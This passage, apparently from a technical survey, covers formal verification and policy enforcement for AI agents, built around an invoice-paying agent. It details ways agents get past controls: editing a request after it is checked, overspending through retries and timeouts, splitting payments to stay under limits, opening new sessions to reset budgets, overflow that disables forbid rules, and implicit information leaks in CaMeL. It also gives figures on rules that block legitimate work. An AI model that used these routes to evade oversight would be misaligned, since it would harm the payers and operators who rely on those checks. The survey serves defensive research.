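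- the agent affects the outside world, the system's records and running tools only through the calls that the Airlock selects;
- a running tool receives nothing from the agent except the call's input, which the Airlock fixes when the call starts;
- what happens during a call does not depend on anything the agent is computing at the time.

An invoice agent with a browser logged in to the bank breaks the first condition. The second condition rules out a subtler attack. Suppose the agent requests a payment of €50 and can still write to the memory that holds the request. After the check passes, the agent changes 50 to 50,000. The bank then receives a payment that was never checked, even though the check itself was correct.

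Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container or small virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network route except, if necessary, to the model provider. For the invoice agent, the first thing to trace is which code can use the bank credential. If only the payment routine can use it, an agent that finds an unexpected network connection still can't log in to the bank.

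Other routes are easy to miss:

- **Shared memory.** *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (2026), which deals with systems code written by an untrusted generator, warns that a component with writable shared memory can change the host's state before it has proposed anything to the checker.
- **A second interface.** A computer-use agent can often get the same result by clicking a button or by calling a tool. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) translates both into one standard description of the effect, so that the same rule applies to each.
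- **Code in the same process.** Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, check each call with a verified core written in Lean, but they protect the interface to it with Python object identity. They acknowledge that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that can run its own Python should be in a separate process.

Complete isolation is sufficient but not necessary. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, an agent may keep direct access to a service if the model covers everything that any agent could do with that access. The invoice agent could safely have a read-only login to the bank if the policy doesn't restrict what it may read there. Isolating the agent also doesn't restrict other people. If an employee can pay from the same account, the €20,000 limit covers only the agent's payments, not all payments from the account.

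### Keeping the records true

Even with complete mediation, the ledger may differ from what the bank has paid. Suppose the runtime adds a payment to T only after the bank confirms it. The runtime sends a request for €5,000, the connection times out, and the bank pays anyway. T has not changed, so the agent can try again, and with enough timeouts it can spend any amount.

The remedy is to count the payment before sending it. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues do this in Agenra, where a call uses up its quota before the tool runs and doesn't get it back if the tool fails. T then becomes an upper limit on what the bank may have paid, which is enough for the rule. However, four failed payments of €5,000 would stop the invoice agent for the rest of the day. A person could restore the allowance after checking with the bank, but that requires an action the agent cannot take and a proof that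 covers it.

Bank fees cause a similar problem. If the bank charges €10 for each transfer, four payments of €5,000 cost €20,040. Either the rule excludes fees, or the runtime must add the largest possible fee to each payment before checking the total. Ciliberto and colleagues treat this as two separate obligations, to show that the records remain a true description of the world and to show that any world fitting an acceptable record is safe. Their payment ledger satisfies the second because actual spending is at most the recorded reservations, which are at most the budget.

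If the ledger exists only in memory, restarting the runtime after a crash resets T to 0 and gives the agent a second allowance. The programmer has to store the ledger on disk and include the restart as a step in the formal model.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied their theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a directed graph. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the runtime moves along the edge with that action's label to the next node. The verified part is the loop that makes these moves. Its interface has four forms of action, and the proof establishes three properties for any sequence of them:

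- The agent reads files only under a chosen workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

The induction needs extra facts about the program, for example that the number of recorded history entries matches the step count. These facts form the invariant, which Dafny must prove holds at the start and after every step. An AI pipeline wrote the specification and the proof. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two PocketFlow programs, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny proved every obligation in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph, so a programmer could recheck the proof after every code change.

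The three properties are modest. The tool-call property requires each recorded call to be on the approved list but puts no condition on its arguments, so if "pay" were on the list, a payment of any size would be allowed. The invoice agent would need its own policy that covers amounts, which the theorem permits but the PocketFlow proof doesn't include. The file property also depends on `StartsWith`, a function that tests whether a path begins with the workspace folder. If paths are plain text and nothing normalizes them first, `/work/../etc/passwd` begins with `/work` but leads to a system file outside it. Anyone relying on the guarantee should first check how the surrounding code handles such paths.

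Dafny then compiles the verified program to Python. In the Python code, the empty method that stands for the model becomes a call to a small piece of connecting code that gets an action from the operator's chosen model. The operator must run this generated Python, since the proof doesn't apply to a separate handwritten version. Moon and Varshney tested the generated code with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

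Other projects handle the gap between a proof and the running code differently. Agenra compiles and runs its Lean core, so its proofs apply to the functions that make the decisions, though its Python layer is still trusted without proof. *PerMIT* (2026), on protecting an agent's long-term memory, has Lean theorems that hold for any agent strategy, but it warns that the checks don't certify that its model matches a deployed runtime.

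The table gives an invented example of how each part of the PocketFlow proof's trusted base could fail if the invoice agent used the same design.

| Trusted part | An error that would defeat the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Written policy | It limits single payments but omits the daily total |
| Definitions that match the abstract model to the program | They match a transfer to S with an instruction to any account |
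| Complete mediation | The agent's process can read the bank password |
| Code that turns the model's text into an action | It runs part of the text as Python |
| Dafny's verifier | It accepts a false proof |
| Dafny's compiler | It translates ≤ wrongly |

Not every error in these parts is dangerous. If the code that reads the model's text mistakes €50 for €500, the company pays the wrong amount, but the runtime still checks the €500 against every limit. The formal guarantee also doesn't cover concurrency or timing.

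### How the guarantee can fail

Moon and Varshney identify three sources of failure in a deployed system: the refinement proof may fail, in which case Dafny rejects it; an outside effect may bypass the modelled interface; or the policy may not capture what its owner intended. A failed proof is the least worrying because it appears before deployment, as long as nobody releases code that Dafny has rejected. The list seems slightly incomplete, since a fault in Dafny's compiler could produce unsafe Python from a correct proof and a sensible policy.

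Moon and Varshney's boldest claim is that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. In the conference abstract, they call it invariant to model capability "over the modeled typed action boundary", and with that qualification the claim is true. The theorem covers every possible sequence of actions, so a more capable model can't produce one that it leaves out.

The proof's assumptions can still fail. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary process gain full control of a machine and went unnoticed for nearly a decade, to show why a sandbox without a proof may fail. The same flaw would also break the assumption of complete mediation, because an agent that took control of the machine could use the bank credential without going through the verified loop. The agent would need some way to run code, which a narrow action interface should deny. If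 there is a way, better models are more likely to find it, as Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests.

A more capable model may also do more harm without breaking any rule. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent optimising within a contract's clauses exploits the gaps between those clauses and the protection the parties wanted. For example, an invoice agent might learn that finance staff never question payments under €5,000 and split a fraudulent invoice into four payments that each satisfy the policy.

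Moon and Varshney reply that these weaknesses are in ordinary software and written rules, where people can find and fix them permanently. This is an advantage over relying on a model's learned behaviour. Still, the probability that a deployed system stays safe can fall as models improve, even though the theorem remains true.

### Checking the orchestration with a model checker

Other researchers check agents in ways that need less proof work or address different questions. One way is to describe the orchestration (the order in which an agent may use its memory, tools and human approvals) as a finite set of states and give it to a model checker. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that does this for workflow graphs. It turns a rule into a small automaton that tracks whether a run has broken the rule, then explores the graph and the automaton together. For the rule "no payment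 before approval", it would look for a counterexample, which is any route that reaches the payment node while the automaton still records "not approved".

*AgentVerify* (2026) also treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices. It has 23 rule templates in temporal logic, covering memory, tools, connections to outside services and contact with people. One forbids deleting a file and then sending an email. Another requires a human confirmation within k steps after a critical action. An owner would have to fill in this template carefully, because if the "critical action" is a completed payment, the formula allows the money to leave before anyone confirms it.

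The method leaves out detail. AgentVerify reduces its test agent to about 120 states, and a state such as "the agent wrote to the database" doesn't include what the agent wrote. To express the invoice agent's daily limit, someone would have to add the running total to the state, which multiplies the number of states. Someone also has to map events to states, and a mistake in that mapping can hide a violation.

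AgentVerify's formal definition covers all possible runs of an agent, but its evaluation checked only recorded runs from 15 synthetic scenarios. The checker that examined complete recordings was 86.67% accurate. Checking simple conditions before and after each action was 80% accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. The live monitor was only 6.67% accurate, because many violations extended over more steps than it could track. It caught none of the six catastrophic failures. The analysis of complete recordings caught all six, but for an invoice agent it would run only after the payment had been made.

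### Checking a workflow before it runs

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to find mistakes in an agent's written workflow before anyone runs it. It represents the workflow as a graph in which each step has preconditions and postconditions. For the invoice agent, the step "extract the amount" might have the postcondition "there is a numeric amount", which "request payment" needs as a precondition. Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step requires. It can also catch an instruction that refers to a previous step's evidence when the model won't be able to see it.

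Wang and colleagues' main assumption, called LLMExec, is that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that satisfies its postconditions. Moon and Varshney assume nothing about the model's choice. LLMExec also doesn't guarantee that the model will produce a correct result, so an invoice containing a prompt injection could lead it to extract the wrong amount in a workflow that had passed every check.

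The checks seem to identify better workflows. On each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used five models to compare three workflows that passed the checks with three that failed. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58.27% on average and the failing ones 43.47%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%. It is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the properties that Lean checked, because there were so few workflows and the passing ones also tended to have better retry loops. Passing verification also doesn't guarantee that a workflow will solve a given problem.

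Language models wrote the conditions for each step. The researchers checked 1,460 of these conditions by hand and found 36 errors (2.47%). Correcting the errors changed none of the verdicts. The system tests LLMExec on an actual run using Lean or Python where a condition is precise and another language model where it isn't. The follow-up, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), keeps this division, so some of its judgements also come from a language model rather than Lean's kernel.

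### Estimating the probability of failure

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) estimates how likely an agent is to reach particular outcomes, without trying to rule out bad behaviour. It watches the agent at work and builds a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions and the probability of each outcome. It estimates the probabilities from how often each transition has occurred and updates them as the agent runs. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates values such as the greatest probability of reaching a successful repair or the expected number of further cycles.

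Koohestani's example is an agent that repairs software bugs. After forming a hypothesis, it might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls 25% of the time. If the expected number of cycles becomes very high, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and the operator can stop it. A proof that the agent never exceeds its permissions wouldn't show that it's stuck.

Koohestani acknowledges that the method offers no guarantee about behaviour it hasn't observed. If the invoice agent has made 10,000 requests and never named an unregistered supplier, an estimate based only on frequencies gives that event a probability of zero. But if an email then arrives with a new prompt injection, those past requests are no longer a good guide to the next one. Developers must also define the states by hand.

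*ProbGuard* (2025) learns its model from recorded runs before deployment. In one example, an agent plans to leave a kitchen with the stove on. The learned model gives a 0.86 probability of staying safe, below the required 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Unlike a refusal by the runtime, the warning works only if the language model acts on it.

Even when a rule depends on an unreliable detector, it is possible to prove an upper bound on the chance of a violation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calculates such bounds without assuming that errors are independent. Suppose two detectors check outgoing messages for personal data, and each misses 1% of cases. Both would miss the same case 0.01% of the time if their errors were independent, but 1% of the time if they failed on the same messages, so the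 safe upper bound is 1%. This bound still depends on the 1% error rates being correct, and an attacker who words messages to fool the detectors can make those rates much higher.

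## Choosing and verifying the engine that applies the rules

In the runtime described so far, the payment condition is part of the program. To change the €5,000 limit, a programmer must edit the code and run the proof again. This works for four rules that one person maintains, but is impractical when the finance, legal and security departments each write rules and change them every month. A policy engine keeps the rules separate from the program. The runtime sends each requested action to the engine, which returns "allow" or "deny".

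The engine is also much larger than the few comparisons in the payment formula, and any of its code that nobody has proved correct adds to the trusted base. A company with a few stable rules is probably better off leaving them in the verified program.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS with an unusually well-verified engine. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a service that uses Cedar to control agents. A gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls and checks each one against the rules before letting it through.

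Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies to it and no forbid rule does. So Cedar refuses any request to which no rule applies, one forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules, and the order of the rules does not matter.

A rule for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"pay",
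  resource
)
when {
  ["Acme", "Borealis"].contains(context.input.supplier) &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 5000
};
```

A payment of €4,500 to Acme goes through, but one of €6,000 doesn't, because no permit rule applies. If Borealis starts sending suspicious invoices, someone in finance can add a rule that forbids all payments to Borealis, without reading the other rules or worrying about where to put the new one.

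The rule takes only the supplier and the amount from the model, and it restricts both. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes such inputs from facts in the user's login token, which the model can't alter. If only some employees may authorise payments, the rule should take the employee's identity from the token.

If a rule causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that rule. Ignoring a permit rule is safe, since it only removes a reason to allow the request, but ignoring a forbid rule can let a bad request through. Cedar has a validator that checks rules against a list of the expected fields and their types, and it rejects a rule with a misspelt field. Its guarantee covers type errors but not arithmetic overflow. For example, a company's only limit on amounts might be a rule that forbids a payment when the day's total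 plus the new amount exceeds €20,000. If the model requests an amount so large that the sum overflows, the forbid rule causes an error and Cedar ignores it, so any general permit rule lets the payment through. Writing the limit as a condition of a permit rule is safer, because an overflow then leads to a refusal.

### Three guarantees

People who call a policy engine "verified" may mean any of three things. The table shows how each could fail for the invoice agent.

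| Guarantee | Example of a failure | Cedar's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's design evaluates rules correctly | A permit rule overrides the ban on Borealis | Lean proofs about a model of the engine |
| A set of rules has a stated property | A new rule allows a payment of €50,000 | An SMT solver, with Lean proofs about the analysis |
| The production code matches the model | The code and the model compare supplier names differently | Random comparison of the two |

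An owner needs all three, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

### Proving the design and testing the code

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS obtained the first and third guarantees. The team wrote a model of the engine in about 1,700 lines of Lean and proved seven properties of it. One is that, for any request, stored data and set of rules, the decision is "deny" if some forbid rule applies. Others are that the engine denies requests by default, that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, and that the engine always terminates. The hardest proof was that a rule accepted by the validator never causes a type error.

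The production engine is a separate program in Rust, so these proofs don't apply to it directly. AWS could have compiled the Lean model to C and deployed that, but few developers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and the generated C would have been hard to debug. Disselkoen and colleagues also judged that tools for proving Rust code correct were not yet good enough.

The team chose instead to compare the two programs on random inputs. A generator produces millions of combinations of rules, data and requests, and both programs process each one. If their answers differ, at least one program is wrong. AWS runs each test for six hours a day. Some parts, such as the parser that reads rules, have no Lean model. The team tests general properties of these parts, for example that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

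By the paper's publication in July 2024, work on the proofs had exposed 4 bugs and random testing had exposed 21, 10 through comparison with the Lean model and 11 through property tests. Some of the bugs were in the model, which rejected a valid internet address. In another case, the two programs measured the length of a string differently, and the team removed the feature because they thought it would confuse users.

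Testing found more bugs than proof, but each method found faults that the other could not easily find. One of the 4 bugs could make the validator run forever, and random testing missed it because the inputs that trigger it are so rare. If a fault appears on one random input in a billion, ten million tests will miss it 99% of the time, but an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random, could still find it. The test generator also limits what testing can find. At first, more than a third of the conditions it wrote were just "true" or "false", and it missed some bugs in the parser because it never produced badly formed rules.

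The match between model and code is therefore the weakest of Cedar's three guarantees. But according to Lean's website, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only when its model, proofs and comparison tests are current. The invoice agent's exposure is also limited, because an attacker who controls the agent's language model can choose only the request. The company writes the rules, so the attacker would find it hard to trigger a bug that appears only with an unusual rule.

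### Checking a set of rules

Even a perfect engine will enforce a bad rule. Cedar has no loops, so software can translate a set of rules into a logical formula and have an SMT solver search it. To find out whether a change allows anything new, the solver looks for a request x with

new(x) and not old(x),

where old(x) and new(x) mean that the old and new rules allow x. If there is no such request, the new rules grant nothing extra. Otherwise the solver returns an example.

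These checks catch mistakes that look harmless. In AWS's example, a shop permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but it now allows more. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to be refused the discount and now gets it. AgentCore also looks for rules that allow everything, rules that can never apply, and forbid rules that cancel a permit rule completely. When someone attaches rules to the gateway, AgentCore rejects them if it finds such an error.

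Comparison alone can't determine whether a change goes too far. Suppose the finance department wants to pay Acme up to €8,000, and someone rewrites the condition as "the amount is at most €5,000 or the supplier is Acme". The solver might return a €6,000 payment to Acme as an example of a newly allowed request. Finance wanted to allow that payment, so the reviewer approves the change without noticing that payments to Acme now have no limit. A better check is to state the property "no payment exceeds €8,000" and ask the solver for a counterexample, which would have to be a payment above €8,000.

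NVIDIA uses policy comparison in OpenShell, its system for running agents in sandboxes. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests and can, in NVIDIA's example, allow a read but block a write through the same interface. OpenShell's Policy Prover uses formal logic to work out what a policy grants and whether a changed policy grants more than the old one. If an agent needs new permissions partway through a long task, a person can review just the difference. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives "decidable policy comparison" as one reason for adopting Cedar. "Decidable" means that some procedure always reaches an answer. Google offers a similar tool for rules in another language, CEL, and *Securing the agentic era* (Google, 2026) shows it checking whether a rewritten rule is equivalent to the original.

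The translation into logic could be wrong, and then the solver would answer a different question from the one the owner asked. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) removes most of this risk for Cedar with Lean proofs about five analyses. The analyses check whether a set of rules denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never allow the same request. Torlak proves that each analysis is sound, so a reported "yes" is true for every valid request, and complete, so every counterexample is real.

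Completeness was difficult because the solver works with infinitely many objects and can return an impossible situation, such as a category of courses that contains itself. SymCert turns the solver's answer into a finite, valid example, and Torlak proves that this repair never changes what the rules do.

An earlier attempt in Dafny produced about 8,000 lines of fragile proof for only part of the language. The Lean version took 158 person-hours for the models and 505 for the proofs. Once these were done, the five analyses took about one working day in total, and supporting three later additions to Cedar took at most eight days each. Queries about AWS's eight published examples took less than a tenth of a second each and revealed possible mistakes in three of them.

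SymCert assumes without proof that the SMT solver is correct. Here too, AWS runs a Rust version as its service and compares it daily with the Lean original.

### Five payments of €4,500

The Cedar rule above allows a payment of €4,500. It also allows five such payments in one day, for a total of €22,500. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so no Cedar rule can add up the payments.

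In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds rules about past actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes rules that can check whether something happened within a period, how many times, with how many different values, and what the values add up to. Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. A budget rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* can be adapted to forbid the invoice agent from making a payment if the amounts in every `request` to pay over the past 24 hours add up to more than €20,000.

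The sum includes the current request. After four payments it is €18,000, and the fifth would raise it to €22,500, so Dogwood refuses the fifth.

The word `request` is essential because Dogwood records one event when the agent requests a payment and another, a `response`, when the payment succeeds. In AWS's example, which InfoQ recounts, three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has been recorded yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. For the same reason, the invoice agent's ledger has to count a payment before it is sent.

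Even the correct rule doesn't enforce a hard daily limit in AgentCore, because the service keeps a separate history for each session and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A caller who starts a second session gets a new €20,000 limit. AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller.

A change of rules can have the same effect. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, adding or updating a history rule ends the active sessions, and the next session starts with an empty history. If the agent has paid €20,000 by noon and an administrator then adjusts any history rule, the agent can pay another €20,000 in the afternoon. A rule can cover at most 24 hours, so a monthly budget is impossible. Those 24 hours run back from the current request instead of starting at midnight, so payments made late one evening reduce the next morning's allowance.

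An owner who uses history rules also loses the second guarantee. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support these rules, and that AWS made Dogwood a separate language partly for this reason.

For the daily limit, it is better to keep the total T in the verified runtime and send it to Cedar with each request. The rule then only has to check that T plus the amount is at most 20,000, which Cedar can evaluate and the solver can analyse for every value of T. The runtime must never take T from the model, and the proof from the previous section must show that the ledger keeps T correct. Dogwood seems better suited to rules about the order of steps within one task, where a fresh session does no harm. *Temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale in the previous hour. *Tether* (2026), a verified engine that also keeps state,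 monitors agents at the operating-system level.

### Rules about what influenced an action

Some rules depend on which earlier events could have influenced an action. When several agents work at once, an approval given to one agent may appear in the log before an unrelated payment by another.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, an engine for such rules. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, described a "policy compiler" for secure agentic systems. FORGE records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE traces the arrows back from it and evaluates the rules on all the events it reaches.

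The rules are in Datalog, a database query language that allows recursive definitions. One of the paper's examples blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted text and secret data both influenced it. Two lines define influence by untrusted text: an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Because the definition is recursive, it covers a chain of events of any length. Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts, so the agent never waits forever for one.

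An owner can check Datalog rules for contradictions and redundancy before using them, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses aren't always complete for recursive rules. FORGE also has weaker evidence for the first guarantee than Cedar. Palumbo and colleagues argue that FORGE enforces its rules by construction if it intercepts every relevant action and records events and influences faithfully. The code that intercepts and records them is in the trusted base. FORGE doesn't cover an agent that writes directly to a network socket, for example.

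FORGE can also refuse an action whose approval is out of date. In one case study, a coding agent may publish its code only after security scans have covered every recent edit. If the agent makes another edit after the scan, it has to scan again. Dogwood has simpler versions, in which an approval expires after a set time or one use.

### A proof for every payment

The Lean-Agent Protocol, from April 2026, requires a proof for each financial action, and the Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues, described earlier, checks a proof with every tool call. Cedar instead relies on a one-time proof of the engine's design, and the engine then evaluates each request without producing a new proof.

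For the invoice agent, a separate proof for each payment would add little. Once the runtime has S, A and T, evaluating the formula takes a few comparisons, and a proof that 4,500 + 13,500 ≤ 20,000 gives the same answer. Proofs are more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as when an agent must show that a schedule of several hundred payments never overdraws any account. An auditor can also recheck a stored proof years later without trusting the engine that approved the payment.

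The agent has to find the proof, so a harmless action may fail because the agent couldn't prove it harmless.

### What refusals cost

The engine itself takes almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. Most of the burden of enforcing the rules, which some researchers call a "verifier tax", is useful work that the agent can no longer finish.

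Palumbo and colleagues measured it on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain prompt injections. The agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In every row below, the runtime also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Further defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
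| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A language model selects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules on the origin of each action and its inputs | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, no important action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The strictest rules prevent few attacks that the rules on origin would miss, and they block almost half of the remaining useful work. Even the rules on origin may not be worthwhile if attacks are rare. Suppose one task in a thousand contains an attack. Per 1,000 tasks, the rules on origin prevent about 0.13 successful attacks and lose about 212 completed tasks. They are worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than about 1,600 times the value of a completed task. For an agent that saves €4 of staff time per invoice, that is a loss of more than about €6,400 per successful attack. Real attackers may do better than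 the fixed attack in this test, which would favour the rules.

Rules can also help an agent complete its tasks. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written airline and retail policies in τ²-Bench, a customer service simulation, into Datalog. Averaged over three models, FORGE raised success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE.

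I think the two results are compatible because following the rules was part of the task in only one case. The customer-service agents were supposed to follow the airline's policy, so blocking a breach often stopped a mistake that would have failed the task. The AgentDojo rules block actions based on where their inputs came from, and many of the blocked actions were ones the user wanted.

False alarms are especially common when rules are not written for the task. In an October 2026 study that replayed agents' runs, generic rules fired on 29.3% of the harmless runs. At that rate, a company with 200 harmless runs a day would get about 59 false alarms. A reviewer who had to check each one would probably start approving them without looking. Before enforcing a new history rule, an owner can run it in AgentCore's log-only mode and count how often it would have blocked ordinary work.

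### After a refusal

How much a refusal disrupts an agent's work depends partly on what the agent does next. FORGE explains each refusal so that the agent can correct its request. In one test, five agents researching drug side effects made 40 unauthorised queries to a US drug database across 15 runs without FORGE. With FORGE, they made none, because the engine blocked 40 attempts and the agents asked for approval before trying again. All 15 answers were still correct, and the mean run time rose from 59 to 67 seconds.

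Telling the agent why an action failed works well when it has missed a step it's allowed to take, but is riskier when it has reached a limit. If the invoice agent learns that a €9,000 payment failed because the maximum is €5,000, it may split the invoice into two payments of €4,500, and both will pass the check. The runtime should instead send the invoice to the finance team and refuse any further payment for it, which requires the pay action to include an invoice number.

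A request to pay an unregistered supplier is even more worrying, because the model may be following instructions planted in an email. The runtime can end the run and alert someone. AWS gives a Dogwood rule that does part of this by blocking transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a request to look up an account. But Dogwood records a denied request and a failed tool as the same kind of event, so the rule will also block legitimate transfers if the bank's server fails during a lookup.

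AgentCore works out which tools the current rules would always deny and omits them from the agent's tool list, so the agent doesn't waste steps trying them. No tool on that list should let the agent edit the rules.

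## Proving that untrusted data cannot steer the agent

The invoice agent's pay action has no field for an account number, because the runtime looks the number up in the supplier register. Suppose some suppliers use several accounts, so the company changes the action to pay(S, A, n), meaning "pay supplier S the amount A at account n". A fraudster then emails that Acme has changed banks, and the model requests pay(Acme, 4,500, n) with the fraudster's account number as n. Acme is on the register, €4,500 is under the limit and so is the day's total, so every condition holds and the runtime pays the fraudster.

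A condition on S, A and n alone can't stop this unless the company goes back to listing every valid account, because the rule on bank details concerns where the number came from. The runtime has to record the origin of each value and keep that record as the program copies and combines values. Researchers have studied this technique, called information-flow control, for ordinary programs since the 1970s, and they call the records labels.

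### Labels and how they combine

The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. They are ordered T ⊑ U, read as "T may flow to U", which means that a program may use trusted data wherever untrusted data would do, but not the reverse. When a program combines two values, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. So T ⊔ U = U, and a sentence that combines the user's trusted request with an untrusted email is untrusted. Secrecy labels work the same way, with L for public, H for secret and L ⊑ H. Labels with such an order and join form a lattice.

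Labels can hold more detail. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also labels a document with the set of people who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both, so the join of the two labels is their intersection. For integrity, the label can be the set of people who may have written the data, and the join is the union. A value can carry one label of each kind.

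The missing rule for the invoice agent is that n must have the label T. This is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can reliably tell which words in a prompt influenced the answer. The safe choice is to give the answer the join of all the labels in the prompt. But then everything the agent requests after reading one email is untrusted, and the rule blocks legitimate payments too. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, which FORGE's developers also used. A simple agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them.

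### Noninterference

Labels are useful only if the program propagates them correctly. The standard definition of "correctly" is noninterference: changing the untrusted inputs never changes a trusted output. For a label m, write x ~ₘ y if x and y agree on everything whose label may flow to m. A deterministic program P that always finishes satisfies noninterference if, for every m,

x ~ₘ y implies P(x) ~ₘ P(y).

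When m = T, if the account number is a trusted output, it must be the same for any two mailboxes that differ only in the text of their emails. When m = L, the formula covers secrecy, so two companies that differ only in their bank balances must produce the same public messages.

The formula compares two runs because one run can't show what would have happened with a different email. A monitor watching a single run can therefore detect a breach of the €20,000 limit, but not a violation of the formula. The proof has to show that the rules for propagating labels make the formula true for every pair of runs.

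### The branch that does not run

It is easy to get those rules wrong. Suppose the company's balance is secret, and a program contains these lines:

```
a = True
b = True
if balance > 1000000: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email(outsider, "yes")
```

A natural way to track secrets is to mark a variable as secret when the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret. The table shows the results of this approach.

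| Step | Balance above €1 million | Balance below €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| First branch | Runs, so a becomes False and secret | Doesn't run, so a stays True and public |
| Second branch | Doesn't run, so b stays True and public | Runs, so b becomes False and public |
| Email | Goes out | Doesn't go out |

In both runs b is public, yet its value reveals whether the balance exceeds €1 million. This is an implicit flow. The monitor can't mark an assignment that never runs, even though the fact that it didn't run carries the information. Fenton described the problem in 1974. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports it in CaMeL, a leading defence against prompt injection. CaMeL blocks an email sent directly from inside the secret branch, but misses this indirect leak.

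The usual remedy is to stop the program if it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. The program above would then stop at the first branch if the balance is high and continue if it is low. An observer can still learn one bit from whether the program stopped, and most noninterference theorems allow this.

A one-bit leak does little damage unless someone can repeat the run. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL runs its tracked code inside an ordinary Python loop, which retries after a failure and has no information tracking. Each attempt can test a different threshold, and 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole number of euros up to a million. An attacker would still have to get such a program written, which is hard in CaMeL because the model that writes the code doesn't see the attacker's text. The flaw matters most to an owner who also distrusts that model.

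### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. A separate quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text but can't call tools. To pay an invoice, the program might get the amount from the quarantined model, look up the supplier's account and make the payment.

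*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity. Under it, untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a step. The data can still corrupt a value, for example by making the quarantined model return the fraudster's account number. CaMeL therefore also tracks where values came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

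CaMeL has no soundness theorem for this tracking, and its developers call formalisation a "crucial direction". Python makes such a theorem harder to prove. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this to dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to inspect and change itself), and recommends a small language designed for security.

Costa and colleagues presented FIDES in the same year. Its planning model works step by step and receives the results of tool calls directly, unless a result has a more restrictive label than the conversation has so far. FIDES stores such a result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them. The designers can limit that answer to yes or no. A policy may then allow the answer to be used in a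 consequential action, because an attacker can control at most one bit of information in it.

FIDES has a theorem, but for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Fix the sequence of tool calls that the agent made, and let g be the combined effect of those calls on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

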